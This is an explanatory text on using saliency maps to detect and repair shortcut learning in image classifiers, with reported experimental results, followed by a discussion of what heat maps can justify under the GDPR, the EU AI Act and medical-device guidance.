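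People cannot see some shortcuts even when the map highlights the right place. A network can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or brain scan, for example, using features that an expert looking at the same region may not recognise. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) therefore ranks the regions of an image by saliency score and correlates the rankings from different models. This can identify regions that connect a diagnosis with an attribute such as sex, without anyone needing to see what the network detected there. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) sorts such regions into several recurring patterns. Both methods need the researcher to name the attribute in advance, so they can locate a suspected shortcut but are less likely to find one that nobody has thought of.

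## Using saliency maps to guide retraining

An engineer who uses saliency maps to find a fault in a model can repair it by changing the training data. The seal researchers, for example, proposed adding pictures of bare black ice. The alternative is explanation-guided training, which penalizes the model when its saliency map highlights the wrong part of the image.

A misleading saliency map usually does less harm when a person uses it only to decide what data to add than when it is the basis for a training penalty. If a wrong map prompts someone to add correctly labelled photographs of black ice, the labels are still correct. A penalty based on an unfaithful map can change the map without changing what the model relies on.

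### Changing the data

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, describe a typical problem in a popular collection of skin photographs. About half the pictures of harmless lesions contain a colourful patch, such as a plaster, but none of the pictures of cancers do. A network can therefore learn that a patch means "harmless". Once a map has drawn attention to the patches, an engineer has several options:

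- Leave out the pictures with patches. This is easy, but it discards half the harmless examples.
- Crop or cover the patches. Cropping works only if the patch is far enough from the lesion.
- Add counterexamples, such as cancers photographed with a patch, or copies of the harmless pictures with the patch edited out.
- Correct the labels, if the maps lead to a mistake by the annotators.

Covering can create a new shortcut if only harmless pictures contain covered areas. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) avoid a fixed mark by shuffling the pixels outside the relevant region of every picture, and reshuffling them each time the network sees it. This destroys any pattern there but keeps the mix of brightness values.

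### Putting the map into the loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the answers are wrong. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a term that is high when the gradients are large in places a person has marked as irrelevant:

loss = −Σₙ log p(correct class of image n) + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log p_nk)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

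The first term penalises wrong answers. In the second term, A_nd is 1 if the person marked pixel d of image n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, x_nd is the pixel's value, and p_nk is the probability the network gives to class k. The third term keeps the network's weights, θ, small. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the second and third terms.

Ross and colleagues chose not to reward large gradients on the object. A confident model can have small gradients there, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

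A model with two weights shows how the penalty works. Let f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ stands for the object and x₂ for a tag. Both inputs are 1 in every training picture, and the correct output is 1. The squared error, (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², depends only on the sum of the weights, so gradient descent from zero raises both weights equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5). When the tag is missing, the score falls from 1 to 0.5.

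The gradient of f with respect to the tag is w₂, so penalising its square gives:

loss = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + λw₂²

Both terms are zero only at (1, 0). Training now ends there, and the score stays at 1 with or without the tag.

A single counterexample would have had the same effect as the penalty. A picture of the object without the tag adds (w₁ − 1)² to the original loss, which again makes (1, 0) the only solution with no error. The penalty is therefore most useful when counterexamples are hard to get.

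Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade depended on the digit during training but was random during testing. Their network was right 96% of the time on ordinary digits but only 55% on the test pictures. Penalising gradients inside the squares brought its accuracy back to the level for ordinary digits.

λ₁ is hard to choose. Engineers normally pick such settings by accuracy on held-out pictures, but if those pictures contain the same shortcut as the training pictures, this method favours a model that uses the shortcut. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal.

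### Other maps and cheaper annotations

Later methods kept the general form of this loss but changed the map. A gradient penalty requires the software to differentiate the gradient again, which Rieger and colleagues say more than doubles the memory needed. Their method, CDEP, splits the class score into a part that comes from a chosen group of pixels and a remainder, and penalises the part that comes from the skin patch. Computing this split takes only a forward pass.

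*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) used Grad-CAM in the penalty. Its networks classified plant leaves as healthy or diseased but had learned to use the nutrient solution in the background. Another method, HINT, rewards a network when its Grad-CAM map highlights the relevant region.

All of these methods need someone to mark regions in at least some of the images. In one of Ross and colleagues' tests, on tiny artificial images, switching the network to a different rule took about 1,000 annotated examples, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some of them.

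Software can sometimes mark the irrelevant areas. Rieger and colleagues found the skin patches by looking for areas whose colour differed from that of typical white skin. On darker skin, the same rule could mark healthy skin, or the lesion itself, as irrelevant.

Ross and colleagues also tried a version without annotations. They trained a network, marked the pixels where its gradients were largest, trained another network with a penalty on gradients at those pixels, and repeated the process. The resulting networks rely on different features, and an expert can choose among them. On the digits with grey squares, the second network already matched the accuracy achieved on ordinary digits. The expert still has to recognise which network is sound, and may have only the saliency maps to judge from.

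### A network that learns from its own maps

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Network Knowledge Prior Guided Learning for Data-Efficient Surface Defect Detection*, use saliency maps as training targets for factory inspection. They first train a classifier to separate defective products from sound ones, then turn its saliency maps into rough outlines with Otsu's threshold. A second network learns to reproduce the outlines as well as to classify the products:

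loss = λ × outline error + (1 − λ) × classification error

The weight λ starts near 1 and falls to 0 during training, so that mistakes in the outlines matter less towards the end.

The main results are given as average precision, which is 100% when a model ranks every defective product above every defect-free one. On 399 pictures of electrical parts, 52 of them with defects, the method scored 100%, and the best competing method that used no hand-drawn outlines scored 98.5%. On a larger set, the scores were 93.94% and 88.01%.

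Other tables in the same paper make these gains hard to interpret. In those tables, the method scores only 84.76% and 68.91% when a quantity called N is zero, and its scores increase as N rises. In the main tables, N is the number of hand-drawn outlines. If it means the same here, the method needed such outlines to reach its best scores. If N is instead the number of maps supplied to the second network, the maps raised the scores by about 15 and 25 points. The second reading would explain why two different map methods have identical scores when N is zero, but the paper does not make clear which reading is correct.

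In either case, the method does not remove shortcuts. If the first network relied on a texture beside the defects, training the second network on its maps would lead the second to rely on that texture too.

### Rewarding a vision-language model for its map

*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that writes out its reasoning before answering a question about an image. The training set has 8,080 questions, each with a box around the part of the image needed for the answer. The model attempts each question eight times. For each attempt, a saliency map traces how image patches contribute to the answer through the reasoning. The reward is the share of the map's score that lies inside the box, plus a point for a correct answer and another for the right format. Training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

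Adding the map reward raised average performance on nine benchmarks by 1.5% over the same kind of training without it. The share of the map inside the box rose from 25.3% to 30.1%, so about 70% still lay outside. A version trained with only the map reward, and no reward for correct answers, averaged just 0.6% below the full method. This suggests the map reward teaches the model something useful, but a comparison with arbitrarily placed boxes would show more clearly whether the boxes' position matters.

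The map measures only what each patch contributes directly to a word, not what reaches the word through other patches. Gong and colleagues argue that such indirect contributions are small, and their map did well in removal tests. But they ran those tests on a model that had not been trained with the map reward. That training could raise the measured share without changing what the model relies on, so the tests need to be repeated afterwards. The benchmarks measure general ability, so they don't show whether the reward removes a known shortcut.

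### Training on where people look

Researchers can also use human attention as the target. Dowling, Porubcin and Czajka (2025), in *AutoSIGHT*, discuss this approach for systems that detect fake irises, such as printed photographs held up to an eye scanner. They describe promising early results from training on regions that people marked by hand, but see a flaw in the annotations. The instructions asked for five regions per picture, so someone who had noticed two useful clues had to mark three more regions.

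Eye tracking avoids this, but it records the glances of novices as well as experts, so Dowling and colleagues built a classifier that estimates from eye movements whether a viewer is behaving like an expert. They used recordings of 6 experts and 53 non-experts. With up to 30 seconds of data, the classifier had an 83% chance of ranking a random expert above a random non-expert. They hope to train detectors on the expert recordings, but the 83% figure measures only how well the classifier recognizes experts. In *CheXthought*, training a model on radiologists' attention did not bring its Grad-CAM maps closer to where the radiologists looked.

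### A clean map can hide the shortcut

In the model with two weights, the gradient is the same everywhere, so removing it at the training pictures removes it for good. Deep networks offer no such guarantee. Suppose the tag instead affects the score through a function s(x₂) that is 0 below 0.4, rises steeply to 1 at 0.6, and then stays flat:

f = 0.5x₁ + 0.5s(x₂)

The output is correct on every training picture. The gradient with respect to the tag is zero at x₂ = 1, so the penalty is also zero, but removing the tag still halves the score.

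*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) shows a similar failure in a small network with two inputs, one of which was a shortcut. After training with the penalty, the gradient for the shortcut was almost zero at every training point, but the network's decisions still changed with the shortcut's value. Keeping the network's weights very small solved this by making the output vary more smoothly. In larger networks, that much smoothing can reduce accuracy.

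The choice of map also affects how successful the repair looks. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, trained networks on digits with misleading squares and measured how strongly three kinds of map highlighted the squares afterwards:

| Training method | Test accuracy | Gradient map on square | Grad-CAM on square | LIME on square |
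|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.9% | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 7.3% | 14.7% | 36.9% |

Each penalty reduced the highlighting of the square most in the type of map it penalised. An engineer who checked the gradient-penalised network with gradient maps would think the repair was perfect, but LIME would still highlight the square. Accuracy is more informative, and by that measure counterexamples worked as well as the gradient penalty.

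On skin photographs, the Grad-CAM penalty cut highlighting of the patches from 35.2% to 0.9% but left accuracy at 88.4%. Friedrich and colleagues regard the cleaner maps as evidence that the method works, but a network that uses much the same evidence as before could equally produce them.

Some gains may not come from the annotations. When Friedrich and colleagues gave CDEP arbitrary masks for the digits, accuracy rose by 17.8 percentage points, nearly as much as the 18.2 points with correct masks. With the gradient penalty, arbitrary masks added 3.3 points and correct ones added 19.9, so the improvement from that method depended on marking the right place.

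### Simple data fixes

For the skin photographs, the simplest repair, training without the patch pictures, worked almost as well as the best penalty, CDEP. Using only test pictures without patches, Rieger and colleagues measured the chance that a network gives a random cancer a higher cancer score than a random harmless lesion. That chance was 0.87 for the ordinary network, 0.88 for one trained without the patch pictures, and 0.89 for one trained with CDEP. The gradient penalty did much worse, at 0.75, but memory limits had prevented a wide search for good settings.

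Viviano and colleagues compared repairs on chest X-rays. For enlarged hearts, 90% of the sick patients in training came from one of two image collections, and the test set reversed this. For pneumonia, they did the same with two directions of X-ray view. The table gives the chance of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing, and the overlap (IoU) between integrated gradients maps and the relevant region:

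| Training method | Heart, ranking | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, ranking | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled surroundings | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| GradMask, another gradient penalty | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

ActDiff trains the network to have similar internal activations for a picture and its shuffled version. It gave the best pneumonia results, but its saliency maps had the worst overlap, so an engineer choosing a method by its maps would have rejected it.

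Shuffling the surroundings did slightly better on average than either gradient penalty, although its results varied a lot between runs. But when the view no longer predicted pneumonia, shuffling reduced the ranking score from 0.76 to 0.50, while both gradient penalties kept it at 0.75.

Balancing the data may help more than any of these repairs. An ordinary network scored 0.93 for enlarged hearts when sick patients came equally from both collections in training and testing, although this score is not directly comparable with the repairs' scores because the test sets differ. Viviano and colleagues also tuned the repairs in the table on pictures in which the misleading pattern was already reversed, an advantage that an engineer may lack.

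### Robust training

Heo and colleagues propose training the network to ignore changes in the marked region instead of penalising its map. For each picture, the software searches for the change to the irrelevant pixels that most increases the error, then trains the network to answer correctly anyway:

loss = error(x) + α × max error(x + m × change)

Here m is 1 for the marked pixels and 0 elsewhere, α sets the weight of the second term, and the change has a maximum size. In the example with the flat function, a change of more than 0.4 to the tag would expose the dependence that the gradient missed. The method uses no saliency map, but people still have to mark the regions.

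Heo and colleagues replaced the background in the plant pictures with a uniform colour and measured accuracy for whichever class did worse. Accuracy was 54.8% with ordinary training, 68.2% with the gradient penalty and 78.5% with robust training. They had no photographs from outside the laboratory, where the original problem would matter.

The skin photographs show what a repair can cost. The last column below is the average of the two groups without patches:

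| Training method | Harmless, with patch | Harmless, no patch | Cancer, no patch | Average without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.5% | 55.9% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 99.0% | 67.1% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| CDEP | 98.9% | 72.1% | 62.2% | 67.2% |
| Robust training | 99.0% | 65.4% | 71.7% | 68.6% |
| Robust training with gradient penalty | 98.8% | 69.6% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

The gradient penalty improved accuracy on harmless lesions without patches, but the network trained with it would miss 368 of every 1,000 cancers instead of 204. The ordinary network had probably treated the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer, so removing that association made the network more likely to classify lesions as harmless. The averages suggest that the map penalties did little to improve its ability to distinguish cancerous from harmless lesions based on the lesions themselves. Combining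 robust training with the gradient penalty did best, but gained only about two points.

Robust training works less well when the shortcut covers many pixels. Heo and colleagues analyse a simple version that adds random noise to the irrelevant features. If D irrelevant features each match the answer exactly before the noise is added, and one real feature predicts it with an error variance of 1/K, the model gives the real feature a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10, that weight is 0.91 for one shortcut pixel but 0.01 for 990, because the noise averages out over many pixels and the network can still use the shortcut. The combined method helped most in a case like this, where a misleading image filled half of each digit picture. Accuracy was 72.5% with the gradient penalty, 67.6% with robust training and 96.9% with both.

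### Checking that the fault is gone

The image edits that confirm a shortcut, such as adding or removing the patch, can also test whether retraining worked. Comparing the old and new models' responses to the same edits shows how much retraining reduced reliance on the shortcut.

The test pictures should include every combination of label and shortcut, with a separate result for each. Heo and colleagues report no result for skin cancers with a patch because the collection contains none. A network that still uses a patch as evidence that a lesion is harmless would be most dangerous for patients with such cancers. Real photographs of these cancers would be the best test, but pasting patches onto existing cancer pictures would be a start.

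It also helps to train a control model with the same penalty but arbitrary masks. If the control improves just as much, the marked regions did not cause the improvement.

A model retrained to avoid one shortcut may use another instead. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised reliance on the patches in the skin photographs, the new maps for some pictures highlighted dark corners, which nobody had marked as irrelevant.

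The seal detector should be tested on photographs from a survey that contributed none of its training photographs. The test set should include black ice without seals, to count false alarms, and seals lying near black ice. A detector that had only learned to reject dark shapes would do well on the ice without seals but miss some of the seals.

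## What a heat map can justify under law and professional standards

A justification has to state the grounds for a decision, give the affected person enough information to contest it, and be true. Suppose a university uses a vision model to watch students through their webcams during an exam. The model flags one student for using a phone, the university cancels her result, and she asks why. The university sends her a video frame overlaid with a heat map, with the warm colours on her right hand.

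The map shows only part of the grounds. Zednik argues that people subject to a decision mostly want to know why the model gave its output, and that answering this means identifying something in the world that the output tracks. A heat map can do this when the highlighted pixels look like something recognisable. Here they look like a hand, so the student still doesn't know whether the model reacted to a phone, a calculator or the way she held her pen.

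If the warm colours had been on a poster behind her, she would have had a good argument straight away. Without that evidence, she needs to know what would have changed the result and needs someone with the power to change it. Innani and colleagues call this contestability, meaning that pathologists and patients can inspect, challenge, override or appeal a model's output. In their example, a pathologist overrides a suggested cancer grade, records the disagreement in the report and triggers a review, none of which requires a heat map.

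A heat map can correctly show where the model found its evidence even if the accused student had no phone, and the video is much better evidence of whether the student had one. Innani and colleagues likewise defend the use of a cancer-grading tool by its validation, calibration, fairness across groups of patients and fit with standard care, and don't include heat maps among their reasons.

### Where the model looked and what it made of it

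In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that a saliency map leaves out how the model used the highlighted region. The paper shows two attention maps for the same photograph of a dog, one as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so they cannot explain why the model would choose either answer. Rudin adds that researchers usually show only the map for the correct class. This hides the problem, and a model that was always wrong could produce equally convincing maps.

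An engineer can reduce this problem by using a class-specific method, such as Grad-CAM, and also showing the map for the rival class. Rudin's other point applies to every method that gives each region a single score, because that score cannot show what the model did with the region.

A statement about a black box can be incomplete and still true. For example, "Covering this region lowers the score by 0.6" describes one fact about the model, and anyone with access to the model can check it. Rudin, like Jacovi and Goldberg, doubts that any explanation of a black box can be completely faithful, but it doesn't follow, as Rudin concludes, that every explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rudin is right, though, that if a tenth of a method's explanations are wrong and nobody knows which, it is hard to rely on any of them.

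Rudin would rather use models that people can understand directly. For images, she claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. The model for diabetic eye disease takes this approach, since its boxes show part of its calculation. If such a model is accurate enough, its boxes are a better justification than a Grad-CAM map, although a doctor still has to work out what the model found in each box.

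### Should validation carry the weight?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods are unlikely to achieve what supporters of explainable AI hope for in decisions about individual patients. Supporters hope that it will build trust among health workers, show how a model reaches its decisions and reduce bias. Ghassemi and colleagues would rely on thorough validation instead, and they caution against making explainability a requirement. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, a 2021 article in *Science*, gives a similar warning.

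Validation measures how likely the model is to be right, which matters most to a patient. If 70 of every 100 flags at her hospital are correct, that figure applies to her whether or not she sees a heat map. The map would add information only if maps of correct flags differed from maps of false ones. In Chapagai and colleagues' study of chest X-rays, the DenseNet's maps concentrated on the chest almost equally in both cases.

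But validation can also miss problems. A shortcut may carry over from one hospital to the next, as patient positioning did in the COVID-19 datasets, and average performance does not show which patients the model fails. Saliency maps can help find such problems. *Radiomics and deep learning for immune checkpoint inhibitor outcomes*, a 2026 review, says that maps which repeatedly highlight image borders or anatomy outside the tumour are cause for concern. A map that highlights the tumour only provides a hypothesis to test.

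Ghassemi would probably accept much of this. According to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of one of Ghassemi's talks, explanations should be used to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. The remaining disagreement is mostly about decisions for individual patients. An auditor who sees a suspicious map can edit the image, rerun the model and collect more data, but a doctor with a patient waiting usually can't.

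Innani and colleagues take what they call a middle position, that explainability is not strictly necessary in every case but contributes strongly to trust, especially in early adoption, high-stakes decisions and regulatory review. The appeal to trust is the weakest part of this position, because heat maps can make people more willing to accept a model without making them better at judging it. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns of an "illusion of interpretability", in which doctors think they have learned how a model works when they have not. The Milan mammography trial better supports showing maps to doctors, despite the weaknesses in its design.

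### The oncology consensus

The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) convened 37 experts, including doctors, computer scientists, ethicists and a patient advocate, to decide what an AI-based biomarker needs before doctors use it. Such a biomarker might be software that predicts from a tissue slide how a cancer will respond to a drug. Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues report the results in *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)*. There were four rounds of consultation with anonymous votes, and consensus required 75% agreement. The experts classed three things as essential: a sound reference standard to compare the software with, good performance, and evidence that the performance holds in new settings.

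Innani and colleagues summarise the result as treating explainability as recommended rather than mandatory. The consensus itself is more specific. It says that explainability "may not be mandatory" and recommends experiments that guard against shortcuts:

- Scramble the model's weights or labels, and confirm that its saliency maps change.
- Hide clinically relevant tissue, and confirm that this harms performance more than altering the background does.
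- Add misleading features such as stains, blur or text, and use attention maps to see whether the model relies on them.
- Check that the highlighted regions are anatomically plausible.

A developer can run these tests of the model before any patient is involved. The panel did not recommend giving each patient or doctor a heat map. The second test does not need a saliency map. The fourth measures plausibility, so it is weak evidence without the others.

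The consensus supports Ghassemi and colleagues' priorities, but it also shows that practice falls short of them. Aldea and colleagues note that clinical validation data were missing for more than 40% of the AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2024. A hospital that declines to rely on heat maps may therefore have little validation data to use instead.

### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

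The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The right mainly covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The student could use this right if the software cancelled her result without anyone reviewing it. A patient usually could not use it if a radiologist read the scan and made the diagnosis.

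Having a person give final approval does not always avoid the rule on automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A university whose staff approved every flag without reviewing it might face a similar argument.

The Court of Justice of the European Union explained the right in more detail in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how.

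Faithfulness matters because of the word "actually". A heat map that does not reflect what the model used cannot describe the procedure the university applied, however sensible it looks. A faithful map would help show which part of the student's image mattered, but it would reveal little about how the model used that part.

The court also suggests telling people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. A lender can say that an applicant with a slightly higher income would have passed. The university could edit the image so that the student's hand is empty, rerun the model and report the new score. If the edit is realistic, she learns more from this than from the heat map. If the model still detects a phone in the edited image, she has strong grounds for an appeal.

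The court does not consider handing over the algorithm a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must still give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. The judgment, as quoted by the data protection blog datenschutz notizen, requires an explanation in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", and a heat map without a caption would probably not meet that requirement.

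The GDPR does not mention saliency maps. Under the court's interpretation, a faithful heat map could be part of an explanation but is unlikely to be enough on its own.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement, and covers software that monitors students for cheating. Medical devices generally qualify as high-risk separately, as products that already have their own EU safety rules. A detector that counts seals belongs to neither group.

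Three articles bear on explanations:

| Article | Who receives the information | What they should be able to do or learn | Role of a saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The organisation that uses the system | Interpret the output and use it properly, with instructions that cover any features for explaining it | Acceptable, but not required |
| 14 | The people who oversee the system | Interpret the output correctly, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Acceptable as an interpretation tool, but not required |
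| 86 | The person affected by a decision | Learn the system's role in the decision and the main elements of that decision | Not mentioned; could illustrate an explanation |

Article 14 gives suppliers a reason to test heat maps on users. A persuasive but unfaithful map could make overseers feel they understand the output and make them less likely to override it. An interpretation tool with that effect would work against the article's purpose.

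Article 86 covers decisions based on the output of an Annex III system, except systems for critical infrastructure such as water and electricity. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The software need not have made the decision alone, so the student could ask for an explanation even if a lecturer had reviewed the flag. The university would have to tell her what part the model played, which a heat map does not show. This might include who checked the model's output and what other evidence they considered.

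Most patients could not use Article 86 to ask about an X-ray classifier, because Annex III does not list medical imaging in general. It does list systems that triage emergency patients, so some hospital software may be covered.

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed the main duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. A second deadline, in August 2028, applies to high-risk AI in products with their own safety rules. As of December 2026, Articles 13 and 14 therefore do not yet bind suppliers of either kind of system. European Parliament Research, in its *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026), likewise reports that the Act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and says that the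 EU has only given itself more time.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. It belongs to the Act's provisions on remedies rather than its chapter on high-risk systems, so a delay to the duties in that chapter does not necessarily delay this right. Organisations that use Annex III systems should check the amended text before assuming that they have until December 2027.

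### Medical devices in the United States

In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles encourage manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic. They are not binding and do not require a saliency map. A manufacturer could offer one as information about the device's logic, but the words "when available" allow for devices without such information.

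Innani and colleagues point out that neither the FDA nor the European certification system specifies how much evidence of explainability is enough. Developers therefore don't know what to submit, and reviewers don't know what to demand. They propose requirements that rise with the risk:

| Risk | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|
| Low, such as pre-screening slides | Pictures may be enough |
| Moderate | Numerical scores for regions or features, with tests of faithfulness |
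| High | Several methods, with tests at several sites |

Under this proposal, an untested heat map would be acceptable only where mistakes matter least. Until regulators adopt something similar, a hospital should not take a product's clearance as evidence that its heat maps are faithful.

### What to disclose with a heat map

Since the law says so little about heat maps, the people who present them largely decide what to disclose. Published recommendations go well beyond naming the method and its settings:

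- Show the map for the main rival class as well. Rudin considers it misleading to show only the map for the correct answer.
- Add a map from a method that hides parts of the image. Innani and colleagues recommend reporting at least one gradient method and one perturbation method, and describing where they disagree.
- Report how the maps performed in tests on similar images. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma*, a 2026 review, recommends comparing them with experts' markings and checking that they stay stable when the image changes slightly.
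- Give the model's confidence, and say how often it is right at that level. A confidence of 90% is misleading if only 70% of such answers are correct.
- Warn people that the explanation may be wrong.
- Tell affected people that a model was involved, and how they can challenge the decision.

The advice on confidence and warnings comes partly from *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020), which reports on a workshop with 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers. The recommendations may therefore not reflect what patients, students or other affected people would ask for. One participant said that officials grow sceptical of a model they cannot override in individual cases, a problem that disclosure will not solve.

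Few people will read all of this beside a picture. An ecologist could put the essentials in a caption and keep the rest on file. For the patch of black ice in Glacier Bay, the caption might read as follows, with invented test results:

> The detector labelled this patch of black ice as a seal, with a confidence of 0.58. The warm colours mark the areas that our method scored highest for "seal". They do not show what the detector mistook for a seal. In 90% of tests on 200 other photographs, covering the warmest area lowered the detector's score more than covering an equal area elsewhere. The settings and the maps for all other known false alarms are available on request.

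The heat map would help a park manager understand one false alarm. To defend the total count, the ecologist would need to have people count the seals in a random sample of the photographs and compare their counts with the detector's.
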